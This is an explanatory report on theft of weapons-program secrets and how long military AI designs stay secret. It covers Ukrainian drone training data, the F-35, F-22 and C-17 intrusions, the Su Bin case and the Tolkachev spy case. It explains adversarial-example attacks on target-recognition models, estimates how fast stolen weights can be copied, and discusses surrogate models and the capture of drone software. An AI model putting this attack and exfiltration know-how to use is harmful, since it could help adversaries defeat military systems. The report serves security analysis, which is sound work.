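# Espionage and insider theft of weapons program data, and how long military AI designs can stay secret

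## What are the secrets of a military AI system, and who could take them?

Espionage against weapons programs is the theft of design data, test records or production know-how, usually by a foreign state. US programs have lost such data many times, including on the F-35 and F-22 fighters and the C-17 transport aircraft. Military AI systems now face the same risk. These are weapons, sensors and planning tools whose behavior comes from a model, a program that learned its task from examples. Before a war starts, an enemy who has the model or its training examples can search for its mistakes and plan how to exploit them. How far a commander can rely on the system therefore depends partly on how long its design stays secret.

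### The parts of a target-recognition model

Ukraine's target-recognition software is a good example of what there is to steal. The Ukrainian military's battle-management system, DELTA, gathers video and reports from the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes a training platform, Avengers Labs, that draws mostly on DELTA. The platform holds 5 million battlefield frames in which people have marked tanks, artillery, air defense systems, infantry and drones. A detection system trained on those frames finds 70% of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Companies can use the same frames to train models for the drone itself. In one common use, a human operator picks the target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight.

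Such a model takes in a video frame as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers and adds up the results. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "tank" and a confidence score. During training, a program compares these boxes with the ones people drew, works out how much each stored number contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times.

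The marked frames are the **training data**. The **architecture** is the model's structure, including its type, layers, inputs and outputs. The **weights** are the model's stored numbers, and together with the architecture they are enough to run a copy. **Source code** is the human-readable program that prepares the data, trains the model and connects it to the camera and autopilot. **Test results** record how often the model is right and when it fails, for example at dusk or when a vehicle is under netting.

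**Algorithmic insights**, the methods and know-how that make a model better, are harder to locate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, notes that no single file contains them. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one.

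Armed forces rarely publish the sizes of these files, but they can be roughly estimated. The raw data is enormous, far larger than the finished model. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* gives the scale of Ukraine's drone data in its title, and Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reported that a training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users had gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage.

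| Part | Rough size | Assumption behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, 5 million still frames | 1 to 5 terabytes | 0.2 to 1 megabyte per frame |
| Training data, 500,000 hours of video | 450 to 900 terabytes | 2 to 4 megabits per second |
| Labels for 5 million frames, without the images | about 1 gigabyte | 200 bytes of text per frame |
| Architecture | kilobytes | one configuration file |
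| Weights of a detector that runs on a drone | 6 to 140 megabytes | 3 to 70 million weights, 2 bytes each |
| Weights of a very large language model, as in a planning tool | 0.5 to 2 terabytes | a trillion weights, half a byte to 2 bytes each |
| Source code | megabytes | text files |
| Test results | megabytes, or far more with recordings | reports and tables |
| Algorithmic insights | a few lines upward | no fixed form |

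Copying the drone detector's weights out of a network over a 100-megabit connection would take about ten seconds. Copying the 5 million frames would take up to five days, and the half-million hours of video more than a year. The footage's size gives it some protection that the weights lack, though a thief may well settle for a sample.

### Where the copies are

People have to label training data before a model can be built, so the labelers see the data too. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, gave much of that work to the startup Enabled Intelligence, under a contract that Breaking Defense described as the largest US government data-labeling project to date. The labels are used in Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding targets in imagery with AI. Enabled Intelligence will also use the half-million hours of Ukrainian footage,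 according to Hale (2026), *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. So one fairly young firm handles training data for two sets of military models.

The prime contractor for Maven, one level above the labelers, is Palantir, a data-analytics company whose contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Palantir's software also underlies a second Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes as a secure environment with visual and thermal images of aerial targets. More than 100 companies already train models there, according to the title of the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Supplying the software does not by itself give Palantir the data, but a flaw in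 its product could affect two armed forces.

Subcontractors also hold parts of a military AI system's secrets. The small software firm Kitware is working on target recognition with Johns Hopkins University under a US Army award of just under $2 million. The public abstract, *Hi-VALUE ATR* (2025), names both partners and describes labeling enough data to cover every sensor and target as infeasible. An adversary can therefore learn whom to target and get a hint of the design before stealing anything.

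Allies can hold these secrets too, and Ukraine has tried to share its battlefield data with them without handing over copies. British firms work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, and Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases them after a delay (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine announced a similar partnership with Germany in April 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). The ministry also screens applicants for Russian owners or managers, sanctions and business in Russia, but these checks cover companies and would miss a spy employed by a company that passes. The perimeter also protects the data better than it protects what firms learn from them, since a firm presumably has to take its trained model out to put it on a drone.

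Governments keep the most sensitive versions of these systems on classified networks separated from the internet, but a weapon in flight carries its software outside those networks, where an enemy can recover it. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had sent it toward the station, and onboard software that Russia had reportedly trained to recognize propane tanks chose the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting, reports that investigators searching Russian drone wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computing module that costs several hundred dollars. Its data were unencrypted, so investigators could see terrain images and code showing which kinds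 of object the drone was to attack.

A chip alone would reveal much less. In *War&Sanctions* (2026), the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reported the same module in a Russian cruise missile but could conclude only that the missile may use AI. A Molniya without a radio link must also carry its model weights on board, but neither The Insider nor DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) mentions anyone extracting them.

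Russia makes a similar claim about the Hornet, an American drone that Ukraine flies. Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026) reported in June that the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin had explained why jamming did not stop the Hornet. He said it uses optical odometry, measuring its own movement from successive camera images. On December 6, Миронов's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026), on the Russian state news site Vesti, reported that Kuzyakin's engineers had opened the drone's "brain" and made it fly simulated missions, finding and destroying targets, until they understood how it worked. The claim rests on Kuzyakin's word, and he has reasons to exaggerate, but the method is plausible for any captured computer that still runs.

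### What the attacker knows

How much a stolen part helps depends on the attack. Researchers have mostly studied the adversarial example, an input that someone alters on purpose so that the model gets it wrong, such as a paint pattern that makes a detector miss a truck. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out the usual formal version. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model, and D a measure of how much two images differ. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

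max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows, often too small for a person to notice.

A **white-box attacker** knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss and how steeply the loss rises. Repeated small steps along the gradient usually produce an image that makes the model fail quickly. A **black-box attacker** sees only the model's outputs. This attacker can submit many trial images and watch the outputs, or train a surrogate model that imitates the target and build the attack on that. Attacks built on the surrogate often also work on the target, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. A **grey-box attacker** knows part of the model or its training.

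Papers differ on which part of the system a grey-box attacker knows. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) the attacker has the training data but not the architecture, while in *DAFAR* (2021) the attacker knows the model but not its added defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) instead lists what a defender might keep secret: the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness, and the ability to query the model. This list suits espionage better than the grey-box label, since thieves take particular files. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021), a study of radar that recognizes human activity, similarly ranks attackers by what they have, from both the model and the data down to only a surrogate trained on similar data.

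Academic work often assumes an attacker with extensive knowledge and access. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. Critics find this unrealistic for war. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, studied attacks that hide objects from Pentagon systems and judged many of them infeasible because they demand too much knowledge and the attacker has no practical way to deliver them. Older methods are often cheaper and work better. RAND's summary of that study adds that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. *DAFAR* similarly assumes that confidentiality and packaging make it hard for an attacker to learn everything about commercial software.

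Theft would answer part of this criticism by giving the attacker knowledge of the model, and a captured drone that still runs would let them query it. They would still have to get the pattern onto the truck and in front of the camera, at the right angle and in the right weather. The taxonomy from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies an attacker's knowledge separately from their capabilities. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an attacker with network access often finds ordinary hacking more practical than mathematical attacks such as adversarial examples. An intruder who can copy the model's weights may also be able to change them.

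### Why a model has no key

Cryptographers have long worked on the assumption that the enemy will learn how a system is designed. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reports that a former official of the US National Security Agency told him the agency routinely assumed that serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

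The principle works for ciphers because the key is small and a user can change it in moments. Carlini and colleagues say that a good secret in machine learning must be easy for the defender to replace if it leaks, and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system.

A model's weights make a poor secret key because they are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing them means training and testing a new model, and a new model trained on the same frames is likely to share many of the old one's blind spots. An attacker who can query the model can learn enough to build a surrogate, and every fielded drone carries a full copy of the weights. Encrypting the file helps against a careless finder, but the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them, so it normally carries the means of decryption. The training data would make an even worse key, since nobody can record the same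 battles again. Fresh randomness, which a model can add to its calculations each time it runs, is closer to a key, because an attacker can know exactly how it works and still not know the next draw. However, this protects only that draw, and a pattern that fools the model on most draws will still work.

### Protected information and the routes of theft

US rules protect weapons data in overlapping ways. **Classified information** is information whose release the government expects to damage national security. It is graded Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and only people with a clearance and a need to know may handle it. **Controlled unclassified information** (CUI) is sensitive but unclassified government data, including many technical drawings and test reports. Contractors may keep CUI on their own networks if those meet a government security standard, and much of it is on ordinary company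 systems connected to the internet. The **International Traffic in Arms Regulations** (ITAR) control who may receive technical data about weapons, whether or not the data are classified. Showing a controlled file to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States.

One target-recognition model can fall under all of these. The imagery may be Secret, a subcontractor's test report CUI, and the source code subject to ITAR. The label on each file largely determines how hard it is to steal, but may not reflect how useful it would be to an enemy.

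An **intrusion** is theft from outside through a computer network. An **insider** is a person with authorized or fraudulently obtained access who takes or leaks data. Strong network defenses help less against insiders, who may need to open the files for their jobs. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told a House committee that both routes threaten frontier AI labs. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he adds distillation, which means training a copy on a model's outputs and requires no stolen file. He also argues that much strategically important technology now lies with private companies, outside the old perimeter of government laboratories and classified programs. Weapons used in combat can also be captured, which no network defense can prevent.

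Three intervals describe how long a secret lasts. **Time to theft** runs from the secret's creation until someone steals it. **Time to detection** runs from the theft until the owner discovers it, and **time to use** runs from the theft until the thief first benefits from it. A thief can benefit long before the owner discovers the theft.

The Molniya case gives a rough idea of the timescale. DroneXL, drawing on the New York Times, dates the first test flights of the AI-guided version to May 2026, and by August 24 it was public that Ukrainian investigators had seen its targeting code. Time to theft, counted from those flights, was therefore under four months. Russia almost certainly knew once the story appeared, so time to detection was at most a few weeks longer than the investigators needed to read the board. Neither account gives the time to use or mentions any Ukrainian countermeasure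 based on the code.

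## What was taken from the F-35, F-22 and C-17 programs, and how soon?

Russia lost the Molniya's targeting code within months because the drone carried it to the enemy. The secrets of a crewed aircraft usually stay at home longer, on the computers of the government and of the companies that design and maintain it. Between about 2006 and 2014, intruders reached such computers for three American programs: the F-35 and F-22 stealth fighters and the C-17 transport. Most of the known routes ran through contractors' networks. US officials have consistently said that the classified parts of the F-35 stayed safe. Nothing public directly contradicts them, but a good deal of useful engineering information was unclassified.

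### The F-35 intrusions

In April 2009 Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal that spies had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics. Six current and former officials confirmed to them that intruders had broken in repeatedly. Lockheed Martin leads the program, with Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems as its main partners and more than a thousand other firms as suppliers. The spies had entered by 2007 through weak points at two or three contractors, and investigators were still finding signs of them in 2008.

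The spies wanted the F-35's design, performance statistics and electronic systems. They also got into the system that diagnoses maintenance problems during flight. They encrypted the data as they took it out, so investigators could not tell exactly what they took. At least one breach seems to have happened in Turkey, which was helping to pay for the aircraft, and in another allied country.

The journalist Shane Harris's 2014 book *@WAR*, excerpted by The World as *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare*, tells the story from the investigators' side. Harris dates the first intrusions to late 2006 and writes that the spies worked for months before anyone noticed. The Air Force knew only that the data seemed to have come from a company rather than a military computer, so it brought in a former military hacker to find the source. He started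 at Lockheed, where the company's lawyers gave him a new laptop that had never been connected to Lockheed's network, and he found nothing useful on it.

Air Force generals then demanded that the contractors cooperate. Over the next several months, the investigators learned that intruders had broken into Lockheed's networks repeatedly, and into those of subcontractors in several countries. More than a year later, they were still finding breaches they had missed. They eventually concluded that the spies had first targeted a different classified program and had switched to the F-35, perhaps less for its fame than because so much of its data lay unprotected on company networks.

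Lockheed's chief financial officer, Bruce Tanner, said in International Business Times' *Lockheed says F-35 classified data not breached* that the company thought the Journal was wrong about successful attacks on the program and knew of no classified breach. But according to Fox News' *Official*, a defense official confirmed a breach nearly two years earlier, also with no loss of classified data, and Lockheed's written statement did not specifically deny intrusions into less sensitive areas. That would put the breach in mid-2007. This fits with Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013), which dates the first news of a hack at BAE Systems to the same year.

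The attackers' identity was less certain in 2009 than it became later. Investigators had linked the break-ins to known Chinese internet addresses and to methods used in earlier attacks, but the Chinese embassy denied any involvement. Dorothy Denning, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, warned in Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* that someone could have hacked computers in China to lay a false trail. She doubted investigators would ever identify the attackers without China's help.

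### The NSA slides and the question of classified data

In January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published slides that the former contractor Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. One slide, in *Analysis of Chinese methods and performed actions* (2015), lists what Chinese intruders had obtained on the F-35: the radar's design (with the numbers and types of its modules), detailed engine schematics, methods for cooling gases, treatments of leading and trailing edges, and contour maps of heating on the aft deck.

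These items mostly concern how well the aircraft can detect targets and avoid detection. The F-35's radar is an array of small solid-state transmitters and receivers, and a rival engineer could use their number and type to make a first estimate of its power. Cooler exhaust makes a jet harder for heat-seeking sensors to find, and a heating map shows where the jet stays hot. Edge treatments are usually meant to reduce radar reflections.

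A second slide covers the wider Chinese campaign, which the NSA called Byzantine Hades. The agency counted more than 30,000 incidents, including more than 500 significant intrusions into Defense Department systems, and put the cost of assessing the damage and rebuilding networks at over $100 million. The stolen material included air refueling schedules in the Pacific, the records of 33,000 Air Force officers, designs for nuclear submarines and anti-aircraft missiles, and export-controlled data on the B-2 bomber, the F-22 and the F-35. The NSA estimated the total at 50 terabytes. For the F-35 alone, it specified only "many terabytes", The Japan Times reported.

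The NSA probably learned some of this from the thieves' computers, since its markings on the slides include the code for communications intelligence. The Washington Free Beacon, which links the stolen data to China's J-20 fighter, reported that another document in the set described how, in late October 2009, the NSA got into a computer used by Chinese hackers. The computer belonged to an operation with ties to the Third Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, roughly the NSA's counterpart.

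Within days, the F-35 program office told Reuters that the documents "rehashed" a 2010 incident that was already public and had compromised only non-classified data (Shalal). It said it expected no harm to the program. China's foreign ministry denied the theft and said such attacks were so complex that their source was extremely hard to identify, according to The Washington Times (2015).

The program office dated the incident to 2010, but the Journal published its story in April 2009. Either the office had the year wrong or this was a separate incident, in which case intruders had come back after what a former Pentagon official had described to the Journal as a thorough cleanup.

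The slides don't show whether the thieves got classified files. The NSA classified the set as top secret but marked each line about the F-35 "(U)", for unclassified. Those marks apply to the wording on the slide, not to the files it describes. Contractors need data like the heating map for ordinary work on materials and maintenance, and some of it may well have been controlled unclassified information. From 2009 onward, officials and Lockheed said that no classified data had been taken. They were in a position to know, but they also had a strong incentive to play down the loss.

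At a hearing on June 19, 2013, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said he was reasonably confident that classified information was well protected but "not at all confident" about unclassified information, Alexander reports in *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*. According to the official U.S. Senate transcript, he called the continuing theft of sensitive design information a major problem and promised stronger consequences for contractors who failed to protect it.

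Senator Jack Reed asked Kendall whether the theft made the aircraft more vulnerable. Kendall replied that it mainly cut the cost and lead time of adversaries' own designs, and that it was "not as much a specific vulnerability". The Journal's sources had been more worried that the data might make the F-35 easier to defend against. Kendall's answer is plausible for engine drawings, because a rival must still build the engine, but it would be much less reassuring about a model's weights, which a thief can use without building anything.

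Neither Kendall nor the program office said that the thefts forced Lockheed to redesign parts of the F-35, as some reports have claimed. When a senator asked for the program's top technical challenges, Kendall named unfinished software, the pilot's helmet display and poor reliability. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the program, did talk about redesigning parts, but because they broke too often. Officials would be unlikely to announce at an open hearing that they were replacing a compromised component, so their silence is weak evidence. Still, no official statement from these years supports the reports, and planners should not count a redesign as a known result of the theft.

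### Two dozen weapons designs and an Australian supplier

A month before that hearing, the press obtained a confidential section of a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel of government and civilian experts that advises the Pentagon. According to the section, hackers had accessed the designs of some two dozen major weapons systems for missile defense, air combat and naval warfare. The board did not blame China, but Nextgov's *Pentagon identifies weapons system designs looted by Chinese hackers* (2013) cited military and industry officials who attributed the vast majority of the breaches to a Chinese campaign. An official told ABC News that the hackers had come in through the networks of private defense companies, and that the extent of the penetration was unclear.

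The board also listed technologies and kinds of file. IDGA's *Report Lists U.S. Weapons System Designs Hit by Chinese Cyber Spies* gives part of the list, which includes signal processing for radars, infrared search and track systems, and "vision-aided" navigation and collision avoidance for one class of unmanned aircraft, an early relative of the software that now steers attack drones. The files included software code, 3D models, technical manuals, supplier data, passwords, e-mail addresses and attendee lists from program reviews. The last three have little engineering value, but an intruder can use them to choose whom to attack next.

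The list has no dates, so it doesn't show how quickly anything was stolen. Hackers who had access to a design did not necessarily copy all of it.

The F-35 program continued to lose data in smaller amounts. The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter* describes a theft of 24,000 files from a US defense contractor, which the Pentagon admitted in 2011, and a break-in at Lockheed the same year by hackers who used duplicates of employees' electronic keys. It was unclear what, if anything, the hackers took from Lockheed. Earlier, in 1996, while three companies were still competing to build the aircraft, the program office released confidential Lockheed cost data by mistake.

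In 2016 intruders took nearly 30 gigabytes of data from an Australian subcontractor, and the theft became public the following year. According to ExecutiveGov, the data covered the F-35 and the P-8 patrol aircraft, and a spokesman for the F-35 office again said the files were not classified. Small suppliers were still a way in about a decade after the first raids and three years after Kendall had promised tougher rules.

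### How Su Bin chose what to steal

Investigators of the F-35 intrusions knew roughly how much data was stolen but not which files. In the Su Bin case, investigators had the thieves' e-mails and Su pleaded guilty, so the court papers describe in detail how this kind of intrusion worked.

Su was a Chinese citizen who lived in Canada and owned Lode-Tech, a specialist in aircraft cable harnesses with a handful of employees. Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the US Air Force's investigative service, describes how Su built contacts across the defense industry and used them to learn who held what information. From October 2008 until 2014 he worked with two Chinese military officers. One of them broke into companies' networks, and Su told him which companies to attack and which files to take.

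Su Bin admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* that on December 14, 2009, he sent the hacker an e-mail titled "Target" with the names and positions of US executives. Three days later he added four people connected with a European company. The usual next step was an e-mail with a link to malicious code, according to an FBI agent cited in Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014). According to the plea agreement, once the hacker was inside a network, he sent Su lists of the files and folders he could see. On January 21, 2010, the hacker sent listings for the C-17 and asked Su which files were important and what they were.

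A few days later, Su replied with a Word document in which he had marked the useful entries in yellow. The document was 1,467 pages long, and he had marked 146 files and folders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). At least 19 of them had "test" or "testing" in their names. Su knew aviation, and his selection saved the hacker from downloading and reading a lot of unneeded material.

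The size of a dataset protects it less when a thief has an expert adviser like Su. With Ukraine's drone footage, such a thief would ask for the labels, the test reports and a sample of the difficult cases.

The group also tried to stay hidden by moving around inside the victim's network and routing its traffic through at least three countries, according to the hackers' own report, which the FBI quoted and Security Affairs reproduces in part.

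By February 2, 2010, Su had estimated the value of categories of C-17 data and shown some of the stolen files to experts in China, who told him they had never seen such material. He also translated documents into Chinese and helped write reports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*, the reports went to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, which handles military intelligence. Su hoped to sell the data but says he never made any money.

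One of those reports, from November 2011, concerned a US military project that the court papers call only Project A. Su wrote that the project's materials had the highest classification the group had seen. That may be true, but he was also asking for support to continue the work, so he had a reason to overstate their importance. Prosecutors charged crimes involving hacking and export-controlled data, not classified information.

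The size of the C-17 theft is also uncertain. Kidwell writes that the hackers took more than 630,000 C-17 files from Boeing, and Nextgov gives the volume as 65 gigabytes. Both figures come from the hackers' own reports. In 2016 prosecutors cited 85,000 files, a number that also came from one of the hackers. At 65 gigabytes, the average file would be about 100 kilobytes if there were 630,000 files and about 765 if there were 85,000, and either size is believable for a mixture of drawings and manuals. Noel Neeman, the FBI agent on the case, acknowledged that the group might have exaggerated its success.

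Firmer evidence comes from one of the listings in Su's e-mails, which matched the files and folders on Boeing's servers in extensive detail, as The Register (2014) reported from the criminal complaint. The complaint also mentions data on 32 US projects and about 220 megabytes that investigators believed related to the F-22. Boeing's servers in Orange County, California, held the detailed files that a manufacturer would need to make the C-17's parts. It is unknown how many of these files reached China, but the hacker could plainly see which files were on the servers.

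Canadian police arrested Su in July 2014. He gave up his fight against extradition, pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received 46 months in prison that July. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and his lawyers for 30.

### A test plan, a missile launcher and seven manuals

To justify a longer sentence, the prosecutors had to prove that particular files were trade secrets and estimate the dollar value of some of the theft. They chose one example for each aircraft.

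The thieves took the F-35's flight test plan. John Korstian, the Lockheed engineer responsible for it, declared that the plan had required 59,959 staff hours to produce, or roughly thirty people working for a year. Lockheed drew it from a larger test plan completed in August 2001, when the aircraft was still being designed. It sets out how many aircraft, flights and flight hours the tests would need, how long each phase would last, which instruments to use, how to transmit and process the data, and every component test. Anyone who reads it learns what the designers thought they had to check. The nearest equivalent for a military AI system is the evaluation plan, which lists the conditions under which the developers expected trouble.

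The copy in Su's e-mail of May 3, 2012, differed from the 2001 original. Korstian found the same English text, interspersed with Chinese, but with a different export number, a different team logo and pictures of a modified Boeing 737 that Lockheed used to test F-35 electronics in flight. That aircraft did not exist in August 2001, so the hackers had presumably stolen a later edition.

The F-22 example was a training presentation of more than 140 pages about the launcher that pushes missiles out of the fighter's internal bay. Carrying missiles inside helps the F-22 avoid radar. Nicolas DeSimini, who led the technical work on the launcher, wrote the presentation with a small team between 2002 and March 2004. It contained three-dimensional renderings, schematics, performance figures and installation instructions, and DeSimini thought a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the original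 work. On April 4, 2010, the hacker sent Su photographs of a computer screen showing the presentation. The FBI later showed DeSimini five such images, so it is uncertain whether the group ever had the whole presentation.

For the C-17, the prosecutors used seven technical orders, which are Air Force operating and maintenance manuals. One was a flight manual supplement that covered the mission computer, and the State Department confirmed that it contained technical data under ITAR. Colonel Amanda Myers, who ran the C-17 program, estimated that the seven had cost $1,875,020 to write. She multiplied the number of pages by the average hours per page and by $200 an hour, with separate figures for text and illustrations. Nobody still knew how many pages had been illustrations in 2010, so for that year she counted them all as text and got $1,527,200.

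The defense disputed both figures, which exceed the $1.5 million threshold for the sentence increase the government wanted. Its expert, Timothy Sestak, who had not read the manuals, arrived at $742,177.50. Another model that the government had considered and dropped gave more than $3 million. All of these figures estimate the cost of writing seven manuals, not what China gained or the harm to the United States if an enemy knew the C-17 well. Kidwell argues that the files as a whole let Chinese engineers reverse-engineer many C-17 components, even though much of the material was neither classified nor export-controlled, but gives no example of such a component.

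### Time to theft and time to detection

The table below covers only intrusions, since insiders may have reached some of these programs earlier. The development and service dates come from the programs' public histories.

| Program | Main development began | First intrusion with a date | US government knew by | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | 2001 | late 2006 (Harris) or 2007 (Gorman and colleagues) | 2007 | 2015, with the Marine Corps |
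| F-22 | 1991 | April 2010 at the latest | July 2014 at the latest | 2005 |
| C-17 | 1981 | January 2010 at the latest | July 2014 at the latest | 1995 |

The theft came five or six years after the start of main development for the F-35, about 19 years after for the F-22 and about 28 years after for the C-17. The programs began as much as twenty years apart, but all three dated intrusions fall between late 2006 and early 2010. By then, American defense contractors had moved their engineering files onto networks that outsiders could reach, and Chinese hackers were breaking into those contractors on a large scale. For most of the C-17's first two decades, nobody could have stolen its files this way, so the 28-year gap doesn't show that its secrets were five times as durable.

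Of the three, the F-35 is the best guide for a program that starts today, because it was still in development when the campaign reached it. Its data was stolen about eight years before the first squadron was ready for combat. The enemy therefore had time to study the design while it was still changing, although some of the stolen data must have been out of date by 2015.

The individual documents give a finer measure.

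| Material | Written | In the thieves' hands by | Age at that point | Described in public charges or shown to engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 launcher presentation | 2002 to March 2004 | April 2010 | 6 to 8 years | July 2014 |
| F-35 flight test plan | after August 2001 | March 2012 | under 11 years | July 2014 |
| C-17 file listings | various dates, at least one file from 2008 | January 2010 | 2 years or less for that file | July 2014 |

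The C-17 row lists a file the hacker could see, a summary of tests from 2008. It is unclear from the court papers whether he copied it. The case still shows that an intruder in a working network finds recent files next to old ones. A document's age when it is stolen depends largely on when the intruder gets in. For a model that a contractor retrains every few months, lasting access would matter much more than a single theft, because the intruder could collect each new version.

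The gaps between the second and last dates run from a little over two years for the test plan to about four and a half years for the C-17 listings. They are only a rough guide to how long detection took, because the hackers may have taken a document well before they e-mailed it, and the FBI must have been reading the e-mails for some time before the complaint became public on July 10, 2014. Neither error can be estimated from the public record.

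Detection was also a long process with no single date. In the F-35 case, someone noticed an intruder within months, but finding the other break-ins took more than a year, and in 2009 investigators still could not say exactly what had been taken. Prosecutors in the Su case knew what some of the files were but could not always say which company had lost them, because so many firms shared the work. The most specific evidence, Su's e-mails and probably part of the NSA's list, came from the thieves' side. A defender without such evidence has to assume the loss of everything the intruder could have reached.

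Both tables also include only discovered thefts, so the true delays are probably longer than the intervals shown here.

### What stayed out of reach

According to the Journal's sources in 2009, data on the F-35's flight controls and sensors was safe because the program kept it on computers not connected to the internet. Harris gives the same account, but adds that investigators had to assume offline computers would be targets too. The NSA's slide complicates this a little, because the stolen data it lists includes the numbers and types of radar modules, which are information about a sensor. The hackers might have found that information in a supplier's unclassified documents or taken it in a later breach. A separate network protects the files on it, but facts about those files can still leak through suppliers' ordinary documents.

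No public account describes the theft of the F-35's complete flight software, some 10 million lines of code by Bogdan's count in 2013. The Defense Science Board listed "software code" among the kinds of material hackers had reached, but didn't name the programs it came from. The closest equivalent in a military AI system is the model's weights, which would benefit from the same separation only if they were never stored on a contractor's internet-connected network. That is harder to arrange for a model than for an aircraft's flight controls, because many outside firms handle the training data and a drone's weights are a small file.

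## What did insiders take, and how long did it go unnoticed?

Keeping the F-35's flight-control data on offline computers protected it from intruders, but not from the engineers who worked on those computers. Engineers in similar positions have taken radar designs, stealth data and sensor blueprints since the Cold War, and several did so for years before anyone noticed.

### What Tolkachev's radar designs were worth

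The best-documented case in the Soviet Union is that of Adolf Tolkachev, a leading systems designer at a Moscow radar institute. He had a top secret clearance and could borrow secret documents from the institute's library. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history by a retired CIA officer based on the agency's files, reports that Tolkachev first approached an American at a Moscow gas station in January 1977. The CIA feared a trap by the KGB, the Soviet security service, and did not answer him for more than a year. In December 1977 he handed over two typed pages on an aircraft's electronics, and a CIA officer finally met him on New Year's Day 1979.

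The CIA's miniature cameras took blurred pictures, so in June 1979 the agency gave him a 35-millimeter Pentax and a clamp to attach it to the back of a chair. He photographed documents at home at lunchtime, while his wife was at work and his son at school, and returned them before the library closed. In winter he could carry more under heavier clothes. At one meeting in June 1980 he delivered almost 200 rolls of film, or about 7,000 photographs if each roll held 36.

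In December 1979 the institute began making borrowers leave their building passes at the library so that they could not walk out with documents. It dropped the rule two months later because the women who made up most of the staff could no longer shop at lunch. When the rule came back in 1981, the CIA forged a pass for Tolkachev, though its technicians needed several attempts to match the color. The card that listed every document he had borrowed would have led investigators to him, so they also forged a clean copy of it.

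A fighter's radar sends out pulses and finds a target's position from the echoes. An opponent trying to hide from the radar or deceive it needs to know its frequencies, the timing of its pulses, and how the receiver separates real echoes from false ones. Listening stations can pick up the signals once the radar is in use, but they can't capture the processing inside the receiver or the builders' test results. Tolkachev supplied formulas, specifications and drawings of oscilloscope traces, and later the results of tests on how well Soviet fighter radars resisted jamming. The CIA had wanted such test data for years and could not get it by technical means.

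He also supplied the information before some of the systems were fully operational. Military analysts at a CIA seminar in May 1979 said it had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". By December, the US Air Force had reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its newest fighters.

According to an internal memorandum of July 1980, Tolkachev's information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered the spying, because they would need that long to design, test and field replacements. On that estimate, a stolen secret stays useful until the theft is detected, plus the time the owner needs to replace the system. Tolkachev delivered his first large batch in January 1979 and the KGB had found him out by June 1985, so the batch would have stayed useful until at least 1993, about 14 years after the theft. Nobody can fully check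 the forecast, because the Soviet Union collapsed first, but a Pentagon task force kept using his material until about 1990.

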